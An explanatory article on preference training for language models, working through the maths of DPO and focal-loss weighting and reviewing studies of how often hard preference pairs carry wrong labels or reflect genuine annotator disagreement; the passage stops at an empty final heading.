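# When Extra Weight on Hard Preference Pairs Amplifies Annotator Error and Disagreement

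## What is a hard preference pair, and how does training give it extra weight?

Developers use preference training to teach a language model which answers people prefer, after it has learned to predict text and imitate sample answers. They collect preference pairs, each containing a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response an annotator preferred. The annotator can be a person or another AI model. Training on thousands of these pairs makes the model more likely to produce responses like the preferred ones and less likely to produce responses like the rejected ones.

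Some preference pairs are harder to learn from than others, and several training methods upweight the hard ones, which means giving them more influence on the model. They do this because a model that has already seen thousands of obvious comparisons learns little from another. But a pair can also be hard because the annotator clicked on the wrong response, and upweighting that pair also amplifies the mistake.

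### From a pair to a loss

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a pair whose prompt is to compute 62944725 + 438869736559012 with no commentary. The winning response gives the correct total, 438869799503737. The losing response garbles the digits of both numbers and gives a total about a tenth of the correct one.

A reward model is a model that learns from such pairs to give each response a score. To connect scores with labels, nearly everyone uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B at

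P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the score, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.50, a lead of 2 gives 0.88, and a deficit of 2 gives 0.12. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

The margin, m, is the score of the labelled winner minus the score of the labelled loser. Training lowers the loss −log σ(m), which is small when the model gives the recorded label a high probability. The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the correct sum 2 points above the garbled one, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 2.13 if it scores the garbled sum 2 points higher.

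Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). They take the score from the language model itself:

r(y) = β · log [π(y) / π₀(y)].

π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y, π₀(y) is the probability under a frozen copy from before preference training (the reference model), and β is a constant that the developer picks. A response scores well if it has become more probable since training began. With w for the winner and l for the loser, the DPO loss is the same expression as before:

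loss = −log σ( β log [π(w) / π₀(w)] − β log [π(l) / π₀(l)] ).

### DPO already favours the pairs it gets wrong

How hard does one pair pull on the model? The slope of the loss gives the answer. The sigmoid has the derivative σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), and 1 − σ(m) equals σ(−m). Differentiating −log σ(m) with respect to the margin therefore leaves −σ(−m), and the chain rule supplies the rest:

gradient = −β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(w) − ∇ log π(l)].

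The bracket sets the direction of the update, making the winner more probable and the loser less. The factor σ(−m) is the pair's weight. At a margin of +2 the weight is 0.12, at 0 it is 0.50, and at −2 it is 0.88. Even without any added upweighting, a pair that the model ranks against its label by 2 points gets about seven times the weight of a pair that it ranks in agreement with its label by the same amount. An ordinary reward model has the same factor in its gradient.

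Rafailov and colleagues considered this weight necessary and reported that the language model could degenerate without it. In *FocalPO*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) treat the same weight as a problem and try to reduce it.

The worked numbers need some care, because DPO's margin measures how far the model has moved since the start of training. At the first step, the model and its reference copy are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.50, even pairs on which the model already strongly favoured the loser. Jang (2024), in *Modulated Intervention Preference Optimization (MIPO)*, argues that DPO therefore fails to distinguish pairs the reference model handles well from pairs it handles badly. Both this criticism and Liu and colleagues' seemingly opposite description of DPO are right, because DPO favours pairs that have moved the wrong way or too little during training,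 regardless of where they started.

The weights may also span a narrower range in practice than 0.12 to 0.88. Gao and colleagues set β to 0.01, so a margin of 2 requires the log-probabilities of the two responses to shift by 200 relative to each other. They count a pair as learned once its margin stays above 0.4, where the weight is still 0.40.

The size of the update depends on more than σ(−m). Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* that the bracket contains each response's gradient divided by its probability, so responses that are already improbable move more.

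### Hard by what measure?

"Hard pair" has no settled meaning, and papers that use the phrase sort their data in quite different ways.

Gao and colleagues measured a pair's difficulty by its loss when held out of training. They split the dataset in half at random, trained a DPO model on each half, and computed each pair's loss under the model that was not trained on it. They did this three times and averaged the losses. They held pairs out because a model can memorise almost any label it trains on, and the loss on a memorised pair reveals little about its difficulty. As a check, they recorded the step at which a model learned each of 300 test pairs, over 40 runs that varied the model and the training data. The order of learning was similar from run to run, and its rank correlation with held-out loss was above 0.92 for all four models.

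Another common sign that a pair is hard is a small margin. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, use a model already trained on preferences to compute each pair's DPO margin, and call the pairs with the smallest margins the hardest. Jang uses only the reference model, comparing the average log-probability per token of the winner with that of the loser. Averaging keeps a long response from looking improbable merely because it is long.

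The rating gap can be computed without running a model, because in many datasets an AI judge has already rated each response. The higher-rated response is labeled as preferred. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) subtract one rating from the other and treat a small difference as a sign of difficulty. Roughly half the pairs had a gap below 1.0 in the two datasets they examined, UltraFeedback (about 61,000 pairs) and a set from the company Argilla (7,000 pairs).

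Split votes require several annotators per pair, as in the two datasets used in *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of responses and marked whether the better one was significantly or only slightly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated each response from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues selected the pairs on which annotators favoured different responses, except those where everyone called a tie or had only a slight preference.

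The most important difference between these measures is whether they depend on the recorded label. Suppose a reward model scores the correct sum 2 points above the garbled one, and then a clerical slip swaps the label:

| Measure | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Margin, with its sign | +2 | −2 |
| Absolute size of the score difference | 2 | 2 |
| Absolute size of the rating gap | unchanged | unchanged |
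| Split of the votes | unchanged | unchanged |

A high loss means the model's scores conflict with the label. A score difference near zero means the model barely separates the two responses, regardless of which one is labelled better. A mislabelled pair with one plainly better response will often have a high loss and a large absolute score difference, so it is hard by the first measure but easy by the second. "Small margin" could refer to either measure, because −5 is smaller than 0.1 if the sign counts but much larger if only the absolute value does.

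The measures also give conflicting results on real data. Gao and colleagues sorted pairs into easy, medium and difficult by held-out loss, then compared the groups' GPT-4 rating gaps and their score differences from a separate reward model, ArmoRM. The difficult pairs tended slightly towards negative score differences, but the three groups overlapped too much for either measure to replace held-out loss. When one paper finds that hard pairs are harmful and another finds that they are useful, the two may have classed different pairs as hard, which is the first thing to check.

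### Four reasons a pair can be hard

A wrong label is one that the annotator would reverse after a careful check. Gao and colleagues found two examples among the pairs with the highest held-out loss in the Argilla data. In one, the prompt asks for punctuation in a short travel slogan. The recorded loser is only the punctuated slogan, while the recorded winner punctuates it too, then introduces "a detailed and long answer" and describes the Alaskan coast. In the other, the prompt asks for a choice between three options. The loser is "Yes." and the winner is several lines of excited chatter that never picks one. In the pairs with the lowest loss in the same dataset, the excited chatter loses. Most likely the model had learned that pattern from the rest of the data, and the mislabelled pair had a high loss because it broke the pattern.

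In a close pair, the two responses are so similar in quality that either label is reasonable. For example, suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and one model answers "Canberra." while another answers "It's Canberra." An annotator who has to choose might pick one today and the other tomorrow, so the label doesn't carry much information.

Annotators also split on a contested pair, but each annotator has a preference. In MultiPref, for example, one pair responds to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and works through a list of factors, while the other is 53 words long and leaves the choice to personal taste. Some people prefer the long answer and others the short one, and looking again will not make them agree. Annotators also disagree when a prompt has two sensible readings, or when one thinks a model should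 refuse a question and another thinks it should answer. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a prompt about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) offers a workable test for telling contested pairs from wrong labels. Disagreement is noise if it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or error, and correcting the mistake or rewriting the guidelines will usually end it. It is signal if annotators have to draw on their own beliefs and experience to answer. Asking annotators how strongly they prefer a response, as MultiPref did, helps tell contested pairs from close ones, because a pair is not a near-tie if two people each mark a different response as significantly better.

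The remaining cause is that the model has not yet learned something, as with the addition problem. Its label is correct, as a calculator can confirm. Gao and colleagues found it near the point in the loss ranking where the performance of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model began to decline, next to a translation from Japanese into Filipino. This kind of hardness depends as much on the model as on the pair, so a larger model or a longer training run may remove it. Advocates of upweighting have this case in mind.

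The causes can overlap, and one measure can pick up several of them. Votes also split when two annotators notice a factual error in a response and two miss it, so some split votes reflect wrong labels rather than differing tastes.

The DPO weight, σ(−m), depends only on the margin m, so a mislabelled slogan and an unlearned sum that both have a margin of −2 get the same weight of 0.88. Close pairs will more often have margins near 0 and weights near 0.50. But Houliston and colleagues argue that once a model has overfitted to bad labels, its margins on ambiguous pairs can also become strongly negative, and these pairs then get large updates too.

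### Adding weight on purpose

One explicit form of upweighting comes from computer vision. A program that looks for objects in a photograph may evaluate 10,000 to 100,000 candidate locations, only a handful of which contain anything, and the easy, empty ones can dominate training. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin et al., 2017) addresses this by multiplying each example's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label and γ is a constant, usually 2. With γ = 2, the loss is cut a hundredfold for an example at p = 0.9, but at most fourfold for one at p = 0.5 or below. The factor never raises a loss, so hard examples gain weight only because the losses of easier examples shrink more.

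Lin and colleagues noted that a focal factor does the opposite of a robust loss, which reduces the influence of examples with large errors in case they are outliers. Using a focal factor assumes that those examples are worth learning from.

For preference pairs, p is σ(m), so the factor applies directly. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a variant used to train a reward model on up to 2.4 million pairs, intended to keep the model from overfitting to the many easy ones. The factor is (1 − 2·max(0, p − ½))^γ, with γ = 2. It equals 1 for every pair that the model ranks against its label and reduces the weight only of pairs that the model already ranks as labeled.

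A pair's weight in training is the size of the loss's slope with respect to the margin m. For the focal loss, this weight is (1 − p)^γ · [(1 − p) − γ p log p], which reduces to σ(−m) when γ is 0. The last column below divides the weight at a margin of −2 by the weight at a margin of +2.

| Loss | Weight at +2 | Weight at 0 | Weight at −2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO or reward model | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 7 |
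| Focal factor, γ = 1 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 36 |
| Focal factor, γ = 2 | 0.005 | 0.30 | 1.08 | 221 |
| InternLM2 variant, γ = 2 | 0.02 | 0.50 to 1.19 | 0.88 | 45 |

A setting that is routine in vision therefore raises the relative weight on misranked pairs from sevenfold to more than two hundredfold. The γ = 1 row shows the version that Liu and colleagues tried on DPO. In InternLM2's formula, the weight jumps at zero, from 0.50 just below to 1.19 just above. The formula therefore gives the most weight to pairs that the model has only just begun to rank correctly, while misranked pairs keep the weight they had under the plain loss.

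Repeated sampling has a similar effect without changing the loss. If a developer shows a pair three times per pass through the data, it has roughly three times the influence. The factor is not exactly three because each showing usually raises the pair's margin, which lowers its weight at the next showing. If the pair's label is wrong, its weight falls only as the model learns the error. Repetition also multiplies the weight the loss already gives a pair, so a pair shown three times at a margin of −2 has about 22 times the influence of a pair shown once at +2.

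The most extreme way to give hard pairs extra weight is to train on them alone, which gives all other pairs a weight of zero. Qi and colleagues compute the margin of every pair and keep the 10% with the smallest margins. Each remaining pair then has ten times its former share of the training data. Hardness is usually measured with a different model from the one that will be trained on the selected pairs.

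They justify the method by arguing that the DPO weight peaks at a margin of zero, where the model is most uncertain. That holds only if no margin is negative. In their own equations, the weight rises from ½ towards 1 as the margin falls below zero, but they set this range aside because well-aligned preference data should not contain it. Yet they rank pairs by the signed margin, as a footnote confirms, so the pairs ranked first are those where the ranking model most strongly favours the response labelled worse. An obvious pair with a wrong label is likely to rank near the top.

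## How often are hard pairs mislabelled, and how often do people disagree?

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset holds about 170,000 pairs of chatbot replies, which crowd workers compared for helpfulness or harmlessness. Each pair has only one label, so there are no split votes and researchers have to find wrong labels indirectly. To do this, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders, each starting from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and averaged the ten margins for every pair.

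The mean margin was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the losing response higher even though they had trained on these labels. In one such pair, the user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The recorded winner is "That's a tough one.", the loser is a paragraph of sensible advice, and the mean margin is −5.86. In a pair with a mean margin of 0.0027, both replies ask someone who wants a running routine what kind they have in mind. In a pair with a mean margin of 9.16, one reply refuses to give out a singer's home address and the other gives an address.

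Wang and colleagues then sorted their validation pairs by mean margin and had GPT-4 label them again. GPT-4's labels matched the human labels for 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest margins, 54.4% of those with margins near zero, and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest margins.

The 16.4% describes only the 500 most extreme pairs, about 3% of the roughly 17,000 in the validation set. GPT-4 agrees with the annotators about half the time when the margin is around zero. Most of the quarter of pairs with negative margins fall between these two groups, and the evidence that they are mislabelled is much weaker. These numbers therefore don't show that a quarter of the dataset is mislabelled.

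### What the flipping test adds

Wang and colleagues also sorted the training pairs by mean margin, cut them into tenths, and trained a new reward model on each tenth alone. Models trained on either of the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set. Models trained on the next two were right about half the time. The other six tenths produced useful models, although the tenth with the highest margins did not produce the best one. When they flipped every label in the two lowest tenths and retrained, the models improved.

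The flipping result adds little evidence that the labels were wrong, because it follows almost automatically from the previous result. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so flipping every label in a training set should reverse the ranking the model learns. A model that was right 40% of the time would then be right about 60% of the time.

Wrong labels are only one possible reason that a model trained on the lowest tenths learns a backwards ranking. Suppose most annotators like thorough replies and a minority like short ones. The minority's labels would collect in the lowest tenths, because they contradict the pattern in the rest of the data. A model trained on those tenths would learn to prefer short replies, and it would do badly on a validation set where most labels favour thorough ones. Flipping the training labels would fix its score, even though no annotator had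 made a mistake.

GPT-4 had no part in training the ten reward models, so its verdicts make it unlikely that the contradictions are just a quirk of Llama 2. But its verdicts may reflect the majority's tastes, and nobody asked the annotators whether they would reverse their labels.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with the roles swapped. It trained a reward model on a language model's labels and treated the human labels as the truth. Agreement between the two sets of labels again fell as the margin fell. Low margins seem to mark the pairs where human and AI labels differ, whichever set the reward model was trained on, but the comparison alone can't show which label is right.

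### How often annotators agree

Human agreement on preference data is already low. Wang and colleagues cite agreement rates of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, and 72.6% among the people who labelled training data for OpenAI, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

If every pair has a right answer, and both sides miss it equally often and independently, 63% agreement implies that each is wrong on about 24% of pairs. That is close to the 25% of pairs with negative margins, but the match depends on those assumptions. Agreement would also be 63% with no errors at all if 74% of the pairs were toss-ups, on which two people agree half the time, and everyone agreed on the rest.

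Agreement also depends heavily on which responses people compare. When Wang and colleagues had people judge the outputs of their finished models, the judges agreed with each other 93% of the time.

Annotators had especially poor choices in the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read 4,200 of the winning responses and judged 43.7% to be harmful. They concluded that annotators had picked these only because the alternative was worse. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed to answer, for example by repeating the question. Only 11.8% were what one would want from a safe assistant. Anthropic had deliberately left harm undefined, so two careful annotators could easily disagree about whether a nonsensical reply was better than a mildly offensive one.

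### A newer audit

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, re-examined HH-RLHF with much stronger models. They had a 9-billion-parameter model predict each human choice, with and without a similar pair in its prompt, and flagged the 8,500 pairs on which the similar examples shifted the prediction most unusually. They then had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare each flagged pair with the similar pair that conflicted with it most and decide whether either label was objectively wrong, with instructions to leave toss-ups alone.

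In one clear error it found, a user who has had a few drinks asks about driving home. The rejected reply advises against driving drunk and offers to call a taxi, while the preferred reply suggests that the user try driving first, as a test.

Gemini judged the label wrong in 32.4% of the flagged training pairs. The random pairs that Song and colleagues used as a control are more useful for estimating how common errors are. Gemini judged the label wrong in 14.9% of those pairs in the training data and 18.4% in the test data, or about one in six.

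That estimate depends heavily on which model is the judge. Song and colleagues gave the flagged test pairs to two more models, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, and all three models gave the same verdict on only 48% of them. Of the 191 test errors that Gemini confirmed, at least one other model also confirmed 118, and both confirmed 38. The models differed mainly in their threshold for marking a label wrong. Song and colleagues collected no new human labels to resolve the disagreements.

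Their data also give a rough estimate of how many hard pairs are mislabelled, if a hard pair is one with a negative margin, meaning that the model ranks the two responses opposite to the label. A model they trained on HH-RLHF with DPO contradicted 59% of the confirmed wrong labels and 29% of the labels in a clean comparison group. If 15% of all labels are wrong, then about 26% of the labels that the model contradicts are wrong. Gemini would probably accept the other roughly three-quarters.

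This calculation treats the confirmed errors as typical of all errors, but they may not be, because Song and colleagues found them by looking for unusual pairs. It also counts every negative margin equally, although a margin of −5.86 averaged over ten models is much stronger evidence of a wrong label than a margin of −0.1 from one model.

Such pairs also appear outside HH-RLHF. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), an independent reward model scored the losing response higher in a "non-negligible number" of cases in UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. A set of code pairs had fewer of these conflicts, perhaps because a syntax error or a missing feature is easier to spot than a slightly worse explanation.

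### Why people split their votes

Zhang and colleagues compared annotators' judgments of the same pairs. They found disagreement on 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the 12,000 in HelpSteer2, not counting splits in which nobody had more than a slight preference. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator found the first response significantly better and at least one found the second significantly better.

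They also report a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

Zhang and colleagues read 100 of the disputed pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. One disagreement can have several causes, so the columns below add up to about 160%.

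| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors, including invented facts and broken output | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
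| What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, well ahead of errors. Underspecified prompts were about as common a cause as errors in HelpSteer2 and somewhat more common in MultiPref. For example, one prompt asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response the model describes itself as a robust and scalable server, while in the other it prints a command prompt and waits for input. Safety and competing refusals were fairly common causes in MultiPref but never came up in the HelpSteer2 sample, so their frequency probably depends on what users asked.

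The errors in the table are in the responses, and some annotators miss them while others weigh them differently. Multiplying the rates shows that disagreements involving an error make up about 6% of all pairs in each dataset. Not all of these pairs end up with a wrong label, since the annotators who caught the error may have outvoted the others.

To check the coding, three of the researchers independently assigned causes to 50 more disagreements from each dataset. Their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, which is moderate agreement and higher than the annotators' agreement on the preferences themselves. But the researchers were inferring the annotators' reasons from the text of the responses. Also, with 100 pairs, a share of 20% has a margin of error of about eight points, so the order of the middle rows is unreliable.

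### Why the two studies blame different things

Wang and colleagues attribute the lowest margins mainly to incorrect labels, while Zhang and colleagues attribute most split votes to differences in taste. Their findings differ partly because they used different datasets, but more because they sorted their pairs in different ways.

Ranking pairs by how strongly a model contradicts the label puts careless clicks on obvious pairs at the bottom. Contested pairs can also have negative margins, though usually closer to zero. Suppose 70% of people prefer the longer response in a certain kind of pair, and the dataset records one person's vote for each pair. A well-calibrated reward model would score the longer response 0.85 higher, since σ(0.85) is 0.70. The 30% of pairs where the vote went to the shorter response would then have a margin of −0.85. A dataset made up entirely of such pairs would have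 a larger share of negative margins than HH-RLHF does, even with no careless labels. The study-advice pair is harder to explain by disagreement, because a margin of −5.86 would mean that about 99.7% of people prefer the response that lost.

Looking for split votes has the opposite bias. It picks up pairs on which people really differ and misses mistakes that all the annotators make.

Split votes don't prove a difference in taste either. If every pair had a right answer and four annotators each independently chose wrongly 10% of the time, they would still split on 34% of pairs, close to MultiPref's 39%. The evidence for differences in taste therefore comes mainly from Zhang and colleagues' reading of the disputed pairs rather than from the rate of disagreement.

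### Asking the same person twice

Asking an annotator the same question twice would help to separate these explanations, and a few researchers have tried it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same responses again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. In some of the rest, they may have moved to or from "about the same" instead of reversing their preference. People were more likely to change a choice they had marked "slightly better" than one they had marked "much better".

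*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines existing datasets for people who contradicted themselves. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings on a 100-point scale, the same annotator's scores for nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of cases. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, scores for two wordings of the same request differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time.

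Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of these annotators had no settled preference and made one up because the form required an answer. Such a vote differs from a wrong label because there may be no considered answer for a careful check to recover. It also differs from a vote on a contested pair, where each person would give the same answer a week later. Some of the split votes in MultiPref are probably of this kind, but we can't tell which because each person voted only once on each pair.

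People also disagree about whether either answer is better. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators judged 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. In 63% of disagreements between two annotators, one called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed fairly well, with a mean kappa of 0.68. If annotators can't call a tie, these milder disagreements become opposite labels about half the time.

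AI judges have similar trouble with close pairs. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, chose 29 pairs of good, evenly matched answers and put each to two small OpenAI models 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict, and for 28% of the pairs more than 20% did. The two judges' majority verdicts agreed on 76% of the pairs. These were older models, and Yagubyan picked the pairs to be difficult.

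*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) measured how judges' consistency changes with the quality gap between two texts. Brocai and Becker used school texts and student essays that people had already rated, and showed each pair to a judge twice with the order reversed. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict both times on 66% of the pairs closest in quality and 96% of the pairs furthest apart. All six judges were less consistent on close pairs in both datasets.

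Brocai and Becker point out that the Bradley–Terry model predicts this, since it treats a comparison of near-equals as almost a coin flip. But the judges' inconsistency depended on the order of the texts. In 97% of the cases where GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict on the school texts, it had picked whichever text came first, while with the essays it nearly always picked the second. If a developer shuffles the order, the labels on these close pairs are something like random, but if the same model's answer is always listed first, they systematically favour or penalise that model.

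### How far do the two sets overlap?

HH-RLHF has no split votes to compare with its margins, so any estimate of the overlap between contradicted and contested pairs has to use other data. Brocai and Becker know of no systematic study of how closely annotator disagreement follows the difference in quality, which is a simpler question.

Some evidence suggests that hard pairs overlap with the pairs people disagree on. *Beyond the Binary* (2024) reports that reward models do worse on the kinds of examples where annotators disagree most. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares models' scores with human preferences on 500 pairs. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rank correlation was 0.43 on all the pairs and 0.25 on the 60% with the most human disagreement. Part of that drop is probably because people's average preference tends to be near the middle when they are divided, which leaves less variation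 for a model to predict.

Other evidence suggests that many contested pairs are not hard for a model. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models give contested pairs almost as large a score difference as pairs everyone agrees on, so a search for small differences would miss many of them.

The overlap must also depend on how a dataset turns votes into labels. If three of four annotators prefer the longer response and the dataset keeps one vote at random, a quarter of such pairs will get the minority's label and probably have a negative margin. None would get that label under a majority vote. Contested pairs should therefore be more common among contradicted pairs in a single-vote dataset like HH-RLHF than in one that aggregates several votes.

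Some bad labels could escape both searches. In HelpSteer2, Song and colleagues found a response to a student who wanted articles about road-reporting systems. It listed several plausible titles credited to bodies such as the IEEE, but the researchers could not verify any of the titles. It scored the maximum 4 for helpfulness, while a similar response with invented statistics scored 1. Song and colleagues suspect that raters reward fluent, well-formatted inventions. If all the raters of a pair do that, their votes don't split, and a reward model trained on enough of their ratings will learn to reproduce those ratings.

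## Why does extra weight multiply wrong labels, and can one label reveal them?

In HH-RLHF, wrong labels seem to be more common among pairs where a model's ranking disagrees with the label than among the rest. If a developer gives those hard pairs extra weight, wrong labels make up a larger share of the total training weight.

Suppose a fraction h of the pairs is hard. A fraction a of the hard pairs and a fraction b of the easy pairs have wrong labels. Each hard pair gets weight w, and each easy pair gets weight 1. Per pair in the dataset, the hard pairs then carry a weight of w·h, of which w·h·a falls on wrong labels. The easy pairs carry 1 − h, of which (1 − h)·b falls on wrong labels. Dividing the weight on wrong labels by the total weight gives

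share on wrong labels = (w·h·a + (1 − h)·b) / (w·h + 1 − h).

For example, let 20% of the pairs be hard, with wrong labels on 40% of the hard pairs and 5% of the easy ones:

| Weight on each hard pair | Share of weight on hard pairs | Share of weight on wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 12% |
| 2 | 33% | 17% |
| 5 | 56% | 24% |
| 10 | 71% | 30% |
| Hard pairs only | 100% | 40% |

Giving hard pairs five times the weight only doubles the share of total weight on wrong labels, because the correctly labelled hard pairs gain weight too. That share is a weighted average of the error rates for hard and easy pairs, so it can't rise above the hard pairs' rate, 40% here, however large the weight. If both kinds of pair had the same error rate, the extra weight wouldn't change the share.

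If 40% of hard labels are wrong, 100 hard pairs push the model the right way 60 times and the wrong way 40 times. That is still a net gain of 20, compared with 90 for 100 easy pairs. But this subtraction assumes that the mistakes are scattered enough to cancel out. If they follow a pattern, such as favouring made-up claims that are stated confidently, the model can learn that pattern.

Song and colleagues' audit of HH-RLHF gives more realistic numbers. By the same rough estimate as before, their DPO-trained model contradicts the labels of about a third of all pairs, and about 26% of those hard pairs and 9% of the easy ones have wrong labels. Giving the hard pairs five times the weight raises the share of total weight on wrong labels from 15% to about 22%, a smaller rise than in the invented example but still a substantial one.

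The formula can understate the problem in two ways. First, plain DPO already gives misranked pairs more weight, so w is above 1 even before a developer adds any. If every hard pair in the invented example had a margin of −2 and every easy pair a margin of +2, wrong labels would get 28% of the weight under plain DPO and 39% with a focal factor of γ = 2. Second, the formula gives every hard pair the same weight, whereas these losses give the most weight to the pairs with the most negative margins. In HH-RLHF, those are the pairs whose labels look worst.

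### Selecting the pairs that a model contradicts

If a model ranks 1,000 pairs correctly but 200 of the labels are wrong, the margin is negative for those 200 pairs and positive for the other 800. A developer who selects the pairs with negative margins, which are the pairs with a loss above 0.69, therefore keeps only the 200 mislabeled pairs.

Selecting the 200 pairs with the closest scores is much safer, because closeness doesn't depend on the label and so doesn't single out the mistakes. If mistakes are equally common everywhere, about 40 of the 200 labels will be wrong. Mistakes are probably more common on close pairs, but even if annotators labelled those pairs by tossing a coin, only about half the labels would be wrong.

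Real models also make mistakes. A model contradicts a label when exactly one of the two is wrong, because two wrong rankings of the same pair agree. If the model ranks a fraction c of the pairs correctly, a fraction e of the labels is wrong, and the two kinds of mistake are independent, then the share of wrong labels among the contradicted pairs is

c·e / (c·e + (1 − c)·(1 − e)).

With 20% of the labels wrong, this gives:

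| Pairs the model ranks correctly | Pairs whose labels it contradicts | Wrong labels among those |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 100% |
| 90% | 26% | 69% |
| 80% | 32% | 50% |
| 70% | 38% | 37% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 0% | 80% | 0% |

Model mistakes and labelling mistakes cause equal numbers of contradictions when the model is right as often as the labels are. When the model is right more often, most contradictions are labelling mistakes, so a better model makes this selection rule worse.

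Researchers have seen the same thing in image classifiers. In *Prioritized training on points that are learnable, worth learning* (2021), a workshop paper, they randomised 10% of the labels and found that the highest-loss images were overwhelmingly mislabelled. The longer version, *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning* (2022), adds that an ambiguous label can also cause a high loss.

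Qi and colleagues got better results than this arithmetic might suggest. They trained reward models on only the 10% of pairs with the lowest signed margins, then scored the models on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses. On all five datasets, the selected tenth gave a higher overall score than a random tenth. It beat the full dataset on one and came close on most of the others. The selected labels can't have been mostly wrong, or the reward models would have learned to rank backwards.

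One of Qi and colleagues' results resembles the toy example. On SHP, a dataset of 385,000 human preferences, the overall score fell from 0.706 to 0.628 when they kept the lowest 5% of pairs instead of the lowest 10%. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because the lowest 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and about 6,000 selected pairs from UltraFeedback were enough for a score of 0.733. A concentration of wrong labels at the bottom of the ranking would produce such a drop, but they analysed the length of the selected pairs and their overlap with other methods' choices, not the accuracy of the labels.

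### When the model is wrong and the label is right

The last row of the table shows the opposite case. A reward model has learned to score long answers higher, and in a set of 1,000 arithmetic pairs, the wrong sum always comes with a page of working. The model therefore ranks every pair backwards. If 200 labels are wrong, its ranking matches those 200 and contradicts the 800 correct ones. Keeping only the contradicted pairs would remove every wrong label, while small-loss selection, which keeps the examples the model fits best, would keep only the wrong labels.

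Advocates of hard examples are right to worry that filtering discards useful data. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023) note in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* that small-loss selection can leave out informative examples near the boundary between two classes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a pipeline that filters preference pairs with language models and reward models. It cautions that some of the discarded pairs were neither incorrect nor useless, because the filtering models make errors too. Re-annotating discarded pairs and using them improved the results.

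A pair's value also depends on which model is learning from it. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs would help two small language models. A pair scored high if the update it would make to the model pointed in the same direction as the average update from 3,000 validation pairs. They found that some pairs helped one model and harmed the other, which couldn't happen if a pair's usefulness depended only on whether its label was right.

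They then continued training on each third of the pairs separately. Training on the lowest-scoring third raised the loss on test pairs and pushed the average test margin below zero. The middle third worked best, because the model eventually overfitted to the highest-scoring third. Low-scoring pairs also tended to have low DPO margins, with a correlation of 0.67 between score and margin in a model with about a billion parameters.

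So the pairs that these models contradicted were more often harmful than helpful, at least when judged by other UltraFeedback pairs. Relying on the same dataset is an important limitation, because if the whole dataset favoured long answers too much, a label that corrected this bias would conflict with most validation pairs and score as harmful.

### How much can one label reveal?

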